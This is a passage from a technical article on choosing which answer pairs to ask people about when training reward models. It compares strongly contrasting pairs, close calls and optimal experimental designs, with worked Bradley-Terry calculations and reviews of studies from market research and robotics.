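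The fourfold saving in comparisons may not carry over to human annotators, because a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied all the labels, including those in the test set. Its labels contain no errors from fatigue or inconsistency, so the experiment could not show whether wide gaps reduce human error. The model also picked the best of 16 answers, which took no human effort. Pukdee and colleagues argue that people could do this with at most log₂N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates only one answer, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, and finding both the best and the worst takes 22.

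The 2,048 pairs would therefore require 30,720 human judgements, or 45,056 with the worst answers included, compared with 8,192 for the ordinary pairs (own calculations). The contrasting pairs save effort only if people can pick the best of many candidates almost at a glance. The paper suggests that this may be true of images. For long answers, running the tournament and then discarding most of its results would be wasteful, especially since the later rounds compare good answers with each other.

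Large margins alone also did not predict accuracy across existing data sets. In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs, again with Skywork's labels:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
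| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats the first two collections, which focus on safety and cover the test pairs poorly. UltraFeedback does best, with the largest margins and fairly high connectivity. Comparing four data sets that differ in many other ways cannot separate the effects of margins and connectivity, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because the test uses its own kind of prompt. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with a rule that the largest margins make the best training data.

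### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that strong preferences can make predictions about other pairs fragile. In their example, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B only 2% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is the sum of the gap for A over C, log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, and the gap for C over B, log(0.02/0.98) = −3.89. The sum is 0.70, which gives a 0.67 probability that people prefer A to B.

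Suppose two training runs each miss the first probability by about one percentage point, so that one model learns 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. The gap for A over C is 9.21 in the first model and 3.90 in the second. Adding −3.89 gives 5.32 and roughly zero, so the first model puts the probability that A beats B at 0.995 and the second puts it at 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first model, but its formula gives 0.995.) Both A and B are far better than C, so each model has to predict a choice between two good options from the difference between two large, imprecisely estimated gaps. Best-versus-worst data contain many comparisons of good answers with bad ones and few of good answers with each other.

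At the original values of 0.99 and 0.02, the predicted probability changes about 22 times as fast as the first known one. If the two known probabilities were drawn at random, it would change more than ten times as fast in only 0.3% of cases (own calculation from the paper's formula). But these cases occur when the known probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they are for strongly contrasting pairs.

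The deviation of one percentage point, from 99% to 99.99%, also cuts the share of dissenters by a factor of 100, from one in 100 to one in 10,000. With a thousand answers to the same question, this difference would be easy to detect. The example therefore applies mainly when each pair gets few answers, which is normal in reward modelling, or when training fails to reproduce the observed shares.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect in a trained language model. They built data sets of stated preferences among dogs, cats and birds, fixed one preference at 99%, varied a second from 0 to 100% and left out the third pair. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. Small changes in the data could move the learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some jumps occurred where the theory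 did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. They conclude that developers must either accept some fragility or weaken strong preferences. They think fragility may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain.

In the running example, the damage shows up in the trade-off rate. Suppose that 25 people judge the dominance pair (1, 1) and 25 judge (1, −1). The first group's answers determine only the sum of the weights, and the second group's only their difference. The information matrix gives a variance of 1/(25 × 0.00247) = 16.2 for the sum and 1/(25 × 0.105) = 0.38 for the difference. A small error in the rate equals 0.75 times the error in the difference minus 0.25 times the error in the sum, so its variance is

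0.5625 × 0.38 + 0.0625 × 16.2 ≈ 1.23

and its approximate standard error is 1.11 (own calculations). With 25 close calls in place of the 25 dominance pairs, it was 0.40.

Even 1.11 is too favourable. In about 94% of samples, all 25 people prefer the better answer in the dominance pair, which makes the estimated sum of the weights infinite. If at least one person dissents on (1, −1), the difference between the weights stays finite, so both weights grow together and their ratio tends to 1. Brevity then appears to matter as much as accuracy. In most of the remaining samples, one person picks the worse answer in the dominance pair, and the estimated sum is log 24 = 3.18 instead of 6. If 22 of 25 people prefer the accurate answer in (1, −1), the fitted rate is then 4.4. A single careless click can therefore move the rate from 1 to 4.4. Neither case recovers the true rate of 2, because a reward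 gap of 6 means odds of 403 to 1, which 25 answers are too few to estimate.

Connectivity does not reveal this problem. If the test pairs are random pairs of answers, with accuracy and brevity spread evenly between 0 and 1, the design with dominance pairs has a connectivity of 6 and the design with close calls only 0.24, although the second design gives more precise estimates of both weights (own calculations). Connectivity depends on the attribute differences but leaves out p(1 − p), the other factor in the information matrix. In the theory of Pukdee and colleagues, predictability enters the error bound separately, through the limit on the size of the rewards.

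In this example, over 95% of best-versus-worst pairs with N = 16 would be dominance pairs, compared with half of random pairs (own calculations). The problem probably eases as attributes are added, since one answer is then rarely better on all of them. With ten independent attributes, only one random pair in 512 is a dominance pair.

### Recovering the order without the exact weights

Defenders of contrasting pairs can reply that infinite weights are easy to prevent and that ranking answers does not require exact weights. Take the typical sample above, with 25 out of 25 for the better answer in (1, 1) and 22 out of 25 for the accurate one in (1, −1). The last column shows the share of random pairs of answers that each fit puts in the right order (own calculations):

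| Fit | Accuracy weight | Brevity weight | Trade-off rate | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | infinite | infinite | tends to 1 | 90% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 4.31 | 2.32 | 1.86 | 99% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 3.31 | 1.35 | 2.44 | 98% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 2.26 | 0.56 | 4.05 | 93% |

Here λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Both weights have the right sign in every row, and even the unpenalised fit orders nine pairs in ten correctly. This is a strong argument for using strongly contrasting pairs if someone only needs a ranking. But the trade-off rate again depends on the penalty, ranging from 1.86 to 4.05. The unpenalised fit's errors are also concentrated in pairs where one answer's advantage in brevity is between one and two times the other's advantage in accuracy. A model with this fault could score well on a broad test and still order every such pair incorrectly.

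A second reply is that the test pairs may not require full coverage, depending on the later task. A reward model that only has to keep harmful answers away from users mostly has to order strongly contrasting pairs. Pukdee and colleagues tested a related idea by changing how often candidates of different quality entered the selection. Their theory implies that the margin between two answers widens when more candidates fall between them in quality. They trained on 512 pairs per task, each matching the best of four candidates with a random one of the others.

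On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns harmful answers, adding low-scoring candidates improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the test was to tell a correct solution from the most convincing wrong one. Adding high-scoring candidates again lowered accuracy, but removing middling ones raised it, although the theory favours candidates that are nearly correct. The authors attribute this to the strength of the original candidates. Their typical score was about 25, the same as for the correct solutions in the test, while the wrong solutions averaged about 15. On this account, a middling candidate was already as good as a correct solution, so it did not help widen the margin between correct and wrong solutions.

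## The case for close calls

In the survey that combined dominance pairs with the pair (1, −1), all 25 people usually picked the better answer of the dominance pair. The developer could have filled in those choices without asking anyone. To avoid this waste, advocates of close calls ask about pairs for which the current reward model gives nearly even odds, a rule that machine-learning researchers call uncertainty sampling.

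Information theory puts a number on the waste. If one option has probability p, the answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one full bit at even odds, the most that a choice between two options can carry. The pair (1, −1) yields 0.53 bits and the dominance pair (1, 1) only 0.025 (own calculations). These figures are upper limits, because some of the surprise in an answer may come from the person's wavering and have nothing to do with the weights.

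A second reason to prefer close calls is that they help more in finding the trade-off rate. Finding the rate means finding the pair that splits people evenly, here (0.5, −1), and a single answer about a lopsided pair does little to locate the even split.

### Utility balance in choice surveys

Market researchers call the same idea utility balance, where "utility" means reward. Designers of traditional choice surveys assume for planning purposes that all weights are zero, so they treat every pair as an even bet, even when the choice is obvious. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, instead used rough prior estimates of the weights and rearranged the attribute levels until the options were closer in utility. In the running example, suppose one answer is accurate and brief and the other is neither. Swapping their brevity scores turns the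 dominance pair (1, 1) into (1, −1), which is closer to an even choice.

Across five survey designs, this process reduced the number of respondents needed for a given error by 10–50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the prior estimates were badly wrong. This matters because a planner who already knew the weights wouldn't need the survey. Huber and Zwerina weighed balance against other aims, such as making the attributes vary independently and showing each level equally often.

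Utility balance can also distort the weights when a survey adapts to each person and asks them to rate how strongly they prefer one option. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, simulated 1,000 respondents with true weights from 10 to 100 on ten product features. The average estimate was 18% too high for the smallest weight and 12% too high for the largest, so the ratio between them fell from 10 to about 9.5. They attribute the bias to a winner's curse, in which software that looks for the pair with the smallest predicted gap tends to find pairs whose gap it has underestimated. The ratings are then larger than predicted and push the weights up, the small ones proportionally more. The bias disappeared when they redrew the errors so that the choice of questions no longer depended on them. They recommend asking for choices, as reward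 modelling usually does, instead of ratings.

### Three cuts through the possible weights

Suppose for now that people always choose the answer with the higher reward. The weights w can be plotted as a point, with the accuracy weight on the horizontal axis and the brevity weight on the vertical axis. For any two answers whose attributes differ by d, the weights that make them tie lie on the line w·d = 0, which passes through the origin. A person's choice between the answers shows which side of this line the true weights are on.

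Since the overall size of the weights doesn't affect error-free choices, one can rescale them to add up to 1. If both are positive, the candidates then form a segment from (0, 1), where only brevity counts, to (1, 0), where only accuracy does. Each pair cuts this segment at one point. The true weights of 4 and 2 sit where accuracy's share is 0.667. Halving the remaining segment three times gives the following sequence (own calculations):

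| Pair shown | Cut at an accuracy share of | Answer with the higher reward | Remaining shares | Remaining trade-off rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | the more accurate | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |
| (0.33, −1) | 0.75 | the briefer | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 3 |
| (0.6, −1) | 0.625 | the more accurate | 0.625 to 0.75 | 1.67 to 3 |

Ten such cuts would leave 0.1% of the original segment, while ten cuts at random points would leave 18% on average. A dominance pair makes no cut because its line misses the segment.

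Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, built a survey method on this geometry. With more attributes, the remaining candidates form a many-sided region, and many different cuts would halve it. If the region is long and thin, the method cuts across its longest axis, because a lengthwise cut would refine what is already known precisely and leave the most uncertain combination of weights as uncertain as before.

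### Volume removal in robotics

People's answers contain errors, so a robot that learns from them can't discard half of the candidate weights outright. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the probability of candidates instead to learn how people want a car to drive. Their system composes two trajectories, asks which one the person prefers and updates a distribution over the possible weights. It multiplies each candidate's probability mass by the probability of the person's answer under that candidate. The total mass lost in this step is the volume removed.

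Let p̄ be the probability that the person chooses the first option, averaged over all candidates. Choosing the first option removes a share 1 − p̄ of the mass, and choosing the second removes a share p̄. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) states the goal as choosing the pair that maximises the smaller of these shares, so that either answer removes a large share. The smaller share is largest at p̄ = ½. Maximising the average share removed, 2p̄(1 − p̄), selects the same pair.

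In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that this method approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate their own trajectories. They then tested it with real users.

### Cutting planes and hypothetical pairs

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, return to hard cuts and calculate where to place them. Their method computes a centre of the remaining region, either a point well away from all its boundaries or one chosen to remove more volume per answer. It then constructs two outcomes that would tie if the weights lay at that centre. The person's choice between them removes the part of the region on the other side of the cut. Because the pairs are hypothetical, the developer can scale the differences until they are meaningful to the person and round the numbers for readability.

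The number of questions depends on

κ = nR/ε

where n is the number of attributes, R is the radius of the box that initially contains the weights, and ε is the error the developer will tolerate. The method needs on the order of n log κ answers. For ten attributes, a radius of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, κ is 1,000 and n log₂ κ is about 100. This is a growth rate and not an exact count, because the result leaves out a constant factor. Halving the tolerance adds only about n questions, up to the same factor, instead of quadrupling the total as in ordinary sampling.

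The potential benefit is larger here than in any other argument for close calls, but the argument assumes that people answer every comparison correctly. Shi and Knox report no experiments testing the method when some answers are wrong. The method also needs pairs with whatever attribute difference it calculates. People can easily compare two invented trips by duration and cost. But if the attributes are 4,096 embedding coordinates, the required difference may not correspond to any two responses that someone could write.

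### Identical options and information gain

When someone compares an answer with an exact copy of itself, the call is as close as possible, but the choice provides no information about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that such a pair maximises volume removal. Every candidate set of weights gives each option a probability of one half, so either choice halves every candidate's mass. This removes half of the volume, the most that any pair can guarantee, but leaves the candidates' relative masses unchanged.

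Bıyık and colleagues attribute the method's good results in practice to its search procedure, which often stops at a more informative pair before it finds the useless optimum. Changing the probability formula can also help. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes an approximation to the choice probability whose maximum is always 1. With one such function, min(1, exp(w·d)), identical options remove no volume.

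Nearly identical options cause the same trouble. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' examples, a robot wants to know how fast to move and considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. Volume removal splits the range in half and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could tell apart. They therefore replace volume removed with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

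information gain = H(p̄) − average over w of H(p_w)

Here p_w is the probability that the person chooses the first option if the weights are w. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights. A good question has a large first term and a small second term, so the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

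Suppose that the weights are either (4, 2) or (2, 4), with equal probability. Four pairs then compare as follows (own calculations):

| Pair | Guaranteed volume removed | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the weights were known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options, (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Near tie, (0.1, −0.1) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
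| Offsetting advantages, (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Dominance pair, (1, 1) | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the first three pairs equally, but information gain is clearly highest for (1, −1). The odds on that pair are even only because the two candidate sets of weights favour opposite options. Under each set, 88% of people would choose the same option. The best question here has the largest possible attribute contrast, as advocates of contrasting pairs would like, but each option is better on one attribute, rather than one option being better on both.

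Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, using 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour based on the weights that information gain recovered. The study is good evidence against volume removal, but it did not compare information gain with a rule that seeks wide reward gaps.

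Another version of uncertainty sampling avoids exact copies but not near ties. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained several reward models on the same comparisons and scored each new pair by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that assign the first option a higher reward. The score ignores how much higher that reward is, so with the candidates (4, 2) and (2, 4), it is the same for (0.1, −0.1) as for (1, −1). Shin and colleagues nevertheless report that this score outperformed the other approaches they tried, including information gain. They picked pairs from recorded robot behaviour, which may include few near ties.

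As the candidates converge on similar weights, information gain itself moves back towards close calls. For small disagreements it is approximately

½ p(1 − p) × variance of the predicted reward gap

measured in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. Among pairs with equally uncertain gaps, the closest call is now best, even though the person will find it hard. This fits the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, in which information gain reduced wrong answers mainly in the early questions. They also use information gain to decide when to stop: the robot asks nothing more once even the best question would cost more than its information is worth.

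Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, whether or not it affects the trade-off rate. After the earlier survey, in which 100 people answered about (1, −1) and another 100 about (0.5, −1), one more answer about the dominance pair would provide 37% as much information as one more about the close call (own calculation). Most of the information from the dominance pair would concern the overall size of the weights, which is of little use to a developer who only wants the trade-off rate.

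### What one wrong answer does

Under the Bradley-Terry model, even someone with true weights of 4 and 2 will often choose the lower-reward answer in the three-cut example. They have an 88% chance of choosing correctly on the first pair, 66% on the second and 60% on the third, and only a 35% chance of getting all three right (own calculations). Errors become more frequent as the method succeeds, because each new pair is closer to the point of indifference.

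If the person gets the first pair wrong by picking the brief, inaccurate answer, hard cuts discard every trade-off rate above 1, including the true rate of 2. The person will probably answer the next two pairs, (1, −0.33) and (1, −0.6), correctly, with chances of 97% and 94%. Those answers leave only rates between 0.6 and 1. Further correct answers push the estimate towards 1 but never above it.

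Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, identify this as the likely reason the 2004 method improved accuracy when people made few errors but not when they made many. The mistake also can't be detected from the data, because each cut passes through the remaining region and either answer is therefore consistent with all the earlier ones. Shi and Knox present their region's lack of conflicts as an advantage, but it would have none after a wrong answer either.

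Toubia and colleagues address this by reducing the probability of the rejected weights without setting it to zero. They assume that a person picks the higher-reward option with a fixed probability, say 80%. After each answer, they multiply the probability of the weights that agree with it by 0.8 and that of the rest by 0.2, then rescale the total to 1. They then choose the next question to split the probability, instead of the remaining region, roughly in half.

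If all accuracy shares start out equally likely, the same wrong first answer lowers the probability that accuracy matters more than brevity from 50% to 20%. Correct answers to the next two questions, which test trade-off rates of 0.45 and 0.75, raise it to 32% and then 51%. The fourth question tests a rate of 1.05, so it nearly repeats the first and gives the person a chance to correct the mistake (own calculations).

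In simulations, allowing for errors and using prior information about preferences improved the polyhedral method where it had been weak. Toubia and colleagues also tried the new methods on more than 2,200 wine consumers and describe the results as promising. They acknowledge that their fixed error rate is a simplification, since people may make more errors when two options are close. Sadigh's soft cuts allow for this by using a probability that depends on the reward gap.

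Probabilistic updating avoids ruling out the true weights, but it is slower than repeated halving. With a fixed error rate of 20%, a question that splits the probability evenly yields 0.28 bits, however many questions came before it (own calculation). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate on the pairs that best locate the trade-off rate approaches 50%, so each answer yields less information than the one before. In the long run, halving the error in the estimated trade-off rate takes about four times as many comparisons, even if every question is chosen perfectly.

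## The case for calculating which pairs to ask about

The close call (0.5, −1) is the best single question about the trade-off rate, but people split evenly on it whether the weights are (4, 2) or (8, 4). A survey therefore needs other pairs too, and a developer can't determine how many from either rule of thumb. Optimal design is a method for calculating what share of the comparisons each available pair should get to make the information matrix I as good as possible by a stated criterion.

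### Three criteria

D-optimality chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of I. With two weights, the confidence region for the fit is an ellipse whose area is proportional to 1/√det I, so this choice makes the area as small as possible. The criterion takes all the weights into account together, and the choice of pairs does not depend on the units. However, an ellipse with a small area can still be long and thin, which leaves one combination of weights poorly known.

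A-optimality minimises the average variance of the weights, which is the mean of the diagonal entries of I⁻¹. A large variance in any one weight raises this average, but the result depends on the units of each feature. If brevity ran from 0 to 10, its weight would be 0.2 instead of 2 and the variance of that weight would be 100 times smaller, so it would add little to the average.

c-optimality minimises cᵀI⁻¹c, the variance of one chosen combination of weights, and protects nothing else. For the trade-off rate in the running example, c is (0.5, −1), because small errors e₁ and e₂ in the two weights shift the rate by about 0.5e₁ − e₂.

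### The best reward gap depends on the question

Suppose first that the developer knows the trade-off rate and wants only the overall scale of the weights. Multiplying both weights by a factor s multiplies every reward gap z by s. Near s = 1, one answer then carries information about s equal to

z²p(1 − p)

The information about the scale is zero for an evenly matched pair, because p stays at one half whatever the scale. It is also small for a very wide gap, where nearly everyone agrees. Setting the derivative to zero gives z(2p − 1) = 2, so the information peaks at 0.44, at a gap of about 2.4, where p is about 0.92. The pair (1, −1), with a gap of 2, gives 0.42, while the dominance pair (1, 1), with a gap of 6, gives only 0.09 (own calculations).

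The trade-off rate needs different pairs. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves the rate unchanged, so moving in the direction of w has no effect on it. The direction c that does matter is therefore perpendicular to w. In the example,

c·w = 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0

A pair whose attribute difference d points along c measures exactly the required combination. Its reward gap w·d is zero, which gives p(1 − p) its largest value, 0.25. Among such pairs, the variance is inversely proportional to the square of the length of d, so the best pair has the largest attribute contrast that the scales allow. Advocates of contrast and advocates of close calls are both partly right here, because the answers should differ widely in their attributes but have equal rewards.

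Fifty comparisons at (0.5, −1) estimate the rate with a variance of 1/(50 × 0.25) = 0.08, or a standard error of about 0.28. No other set of 50 comparisons can give a smaller variance, because each answer provides at most 0.25 units of information about the brevity weight, even if the developer already knows the accuracy weight exactly. This limit holds because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25 and the brevity scores never differ by more than 1.

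The figure of 0.28 depends on knowing the scale from another source, because these 50 answers don't determine it. Suppose 30 of the 50 people prefer the more accurate answer. Then 0.5w₁ − w₂ = log(30/20) = 0.41, and the rate is 2 + 0.81/w₂. That is 2.4 if the brevity weight is 2, but 3.6 if it is 0.5. The answers would give the rate without the scale only if they were split exactly evenly.

### What a mixed survey costs

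Some comparisons must therefore use pairs with a wider gap. The table shows approximate standard errors for four ways to divide 50 comparisons among pairs (own calculations). In the pair (0, −1), the two answers are equally accurate and differ only in brevity.

| Survey | Pairs shown | Accuracy weight | Brevity weight | Trade-off rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-optimal for the rate | 50 × (0.5, −1) | undetermined | undetermined | 0.28 |
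| Mixed | 30 × (0.5, −1), 10 × (1, −1), 10 × (0, −1) | 1.38 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| D-optimal | 25 × (0.89, −1), 25 × (0.11, −1) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| A-optimal (rounded) | 20 × (1, −1), 30 × (0, −1) | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The mixed survey needs about 65 comparisons to estimate the rate as precisely as 50 close calls would if the scale were known. The extra 15 or so seem worthwhile because the mixed survey makes it possible to compute the rate at all. The D-optimal survey also gives smaller standard errors on all three estimates than the earlier survey with 25 answers each to (1, −1) and (0.5, −1).

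These figures are for large samples. In practice, the best-fitting weights are sometimes infinite, which happens in about 10% of A-optimal samples, 8% of mixed ones and 2% of D-optimal ones. It happens least often with the D-optimal survey because its pairs have gaps of only about 1.5 in either direction, so people split roughly 82 to 18 and samples rarely lack dissenters.

Schwabe, Graßhoff and colleagues, in *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models*, constructed optimal comparisons for a wider class of surveys, in which one attribute, such as price, can take any value. These comparisons are also close to utility balance, or an even split.

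### Picking pairs greedily from a pool

Developers usually have a fixed pool of answers and cannot order a pair with an accuracy difference of exactly 0.89. A greedy algorithm builds a good set one pair at a time. For D-optimality it relies on the identity

det(I + p(1 − p) d dᵀ) = det I × (1 + p(1 − p) dᵀI⁻¹d)

The pair that raises the determinant most is the one with the highest score p(1 − p) dᵀI⁻¹d, which is the variance of the person's answer times the variance of the predicted reward gap. The algorithm runs as follows:

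1. Start with I equal to a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, so that it has an inverse.
2. Compute the score of every pair in the pool.
3. Add the pair with the highest score to the survey and update I⁻¹.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The developer can run this calculation without collecting answers along the way, provided they have some value to use for p. For the other criteria, only the score changes. For c-optimality, the score is the reduction in the variance of interest, p(1 − p)(cᵀI⁻¹d)² / (1 + p(1 − p) dᵀI⁻¹d).

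With the three pairs in the pool, the true weights and λ = 0.01, the first scores are 31 for (0.5, −1), 21 for (1, −1) and 0.5 for (1, 1), so the algorithm picks the close call, (0.5, −1). That answer would reduce the uncertainty about the rate but not about the scale. The scores then become 1.0, 2.7 and 0.4, so the second pick is (1, −1). In the long run, the algorithm divides the comparisons about equally between these two pairs and never picks the dominance pair, (1, 1) (own calculations).

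The score equals the approximate information gain from the previous section, up to a factor of one half. Adaptive selection computes the score with weights refitted after each answer, while a fixed design computes it before any answers arrive.

### A good design for the wrong weights

The main objection is that the method is circular, because the score contains p, which depends on the unknown weights. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed set of weights. Graßhoff and Schwabe showed in *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the weights, but they worked this out completely only for elementary cases. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, credits them with solving the two-factor case and adds that general results seem difficult to obtain for anything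 more complex.

More is known about models that give each option its own strength and use no attributes. According to *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019), when a D-optimal design uses the smallest workable number of pairs, those pairs form a chain, with each option compared to the next. A design that compares every option to one common baseline is therefore never D-optimal if there are more than three options. But the best order for the chain depends on the unknown strengths.

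Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, simulated surveys that ignore the strengths and show every possible choice set equally often. As the strengths differed more, these surveys lost more efficiency and the optimal design concentrated on fewer sets. The paper also computes optimal designs for two real data sets, using strengths estimated from the data. Both studies had been less efficient than an equal allocation would have been.

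The loss can be large even with two attributes. The next table gives the D-efficiency of several surveys (own calculations). A survey's D-efficiency is the share of its comparisons that the best survey would need to reach the same determinant. The true weights are either (4, 2) or (2, 4).

| Survey, in equal shares | True weights (4, 2) | True weights (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal for (4, 2): (0.89, −1), (0.11, −1) | 100% | 30% |
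| A hedge: (0.5, −1), (1, −0.5) | 71% | 71% |
| D-optimal if p(1 − p) is ignored: (1, 1), (1, −1) | 29% | 29% |
| The same without dominance pairs: (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, −1) | 72% | 72% |

A developer who wrongly assumed weights of (4, 2) would need more than three times as many comparisons as one who had guessed correctly.

### Pilot rounds and priors

The obvious remedy is a pilot round, in which the developer uses some of the comparisons to fit provisional weights, then chooses the remaining pairs based on those weights. This works if the pilot is large enough, but a larger pilot leaves fewer comparisons that can benefit from it.

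Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, tested pilots of different sizes in a simulation with 36 weights and 500 comparisons. They used a D-optimal design that ignores p(1 − p) during the pilot and a D-optimal design based on the fitted weights afterwards. They compared this approach with using the first design throughout and with a design that used the true weights.

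| Design | Largest prediction error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true weights | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| Ignores p(1 − p) throughout | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| Pilot of 400 | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| Pilot of 300 | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Pilot of 200 | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Pilot of 100 | 100.4 | 14.2% |

The provisional weights made the largest prediction error worse overall, especially when the pilot was short. A pilot of 100 gives fewer than three answers per weight. Logistic regression tends to exaggerate weights in samples that small, which would make many useful pairs look too predictable to ask about. Mukherjee and colleagues do not test this explanation. With the longer pilots, about the same share of pairs ended up in the wrong order as with no pilot. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that pilots are not worth the added complexity.

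That conclusion may not extend to surveys with many lopsided pairs. In this simulation, the typical reward gap between two random answers is only about 0.8, at which p(1 − p) is still 0.21 (own calculation from the set-up). Even so, the design that used the true weights had a 42% lower prediction error than the one that ignored p(1 − p). Good information about the weights is therefore useful, but it is hard to get from a small pilot.

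A developer can avoid relying on a single guess at the weights by averaging over a prior. The developer lists plausible weights, computes log det I for each, and picks the survey with the highest average. If (4, 2) and (2, 4) are equally plausible, the hedge in the efficiency table already reaches 71% in both cases, and the survey with the highest average would do at least as well on that average. Even a quite vague prior can help, such as one that assumes only that both attributes are desirable and neither matters more than five times as much as the other. Glickman and Jensen, in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, point out that ordinary paired-comparison designs make such prior information difficult to use, and that tournament organisers, who often know a lot about the players, resort to ad hoc rules. Designs based on prior information also made separation much rarer in the pay-package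 simulations of Kessels and colleagues.

A developer who does not trust any prior can instead choose the design that maximises the lowest efficiency over all the weights considered possible. Graßhoff and Schwabe propose such "maximin" designs and report that they perform well for all parameter settings.

### What happens to dominance pairs when p(1 − p) is ignored

The simplest reply is to drop p(1 − p) from the calculation. The information matrix then becomes

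V = Σ d dᵀ

which contains no weights, so the developer can compute the design from the answers' attributes alone. This amounts to assuming that people are indifferent between the two options in every pair, as traditional market researchers did.

Without the factor p(1 − p), a dominance pair looks as informative as any other pair with the same attribute contrast. In the running example, the design that maximises det V splits the comparisons equally between (1, 1) and (1, −1), because these differences are as long as possible and perpendicular to each other. This is the survey discussed under strongly contrasting pairs, which left the trade-off rate poorly determined. The greedy algorithm has the same flaw on the three-pair pool, where it alternates between (1, 1) and (1, −1) and never selects the close call.

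The problem is easy to fix if the attributes have names. A developer who knows that accuracy and brevity are both good can remove every dominance pair and then maximise det V over the rest. The best design divides the comparisons equally between (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, −1), and its D-efficiency is 72% instead of 29%. This method requires only the signs of the weights, but it doesn't work for the coordinates of an embedding, because nobody knows in advance which direction of a coordinate people prefer.

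Leaving p(1 − p) out of V does less harm when all the reward gaps are modest. If no gap exceeds 2, p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25, so V misjudges the relative value of two pairs by a factor of at most 2.4. If gaps reach 6, the factor can reach 101 (own calculations). Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, accept this drawback in a method that learns from comparisons between whole sequences of behaviour and picks its questions by greedy design. They use V because they can update it and its inverse with little computation after each comparison, but the radius of their confidence region then grows with √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). √κ is about 3 for gaps of up to 2 and about 20 for gaps of up to 6. Putting p(1 − p) back into the matrix would remove √κ from the confidence region, but they note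 that it reappears in the known bounds on how well the learned behaviour performs.

### Optimal design for language models

Two papers from 2024 applied these ideas to the data used to train language models. Both assume a linear reward on a known, fixed embedding, choose all the pairs before anyone labels them, and drop p(1 − p).

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that choosing the questions in advance suits labelling in practice, because waiting for each person's answer before choosing the next question is unrealistic. As a compromise, they suggest asking questions in batches and calculating a new design after each batch. Their method starts from a large collection of prompts, each with several answers, and treats every pair of answers to the same prompt as a possible question. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which handles large problems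 by taking a series of simple steps, finds a nearly optimal share of the questions to give each pair. People then answer the selected questions, and the developer fits the weights once, with a ridge penalty.

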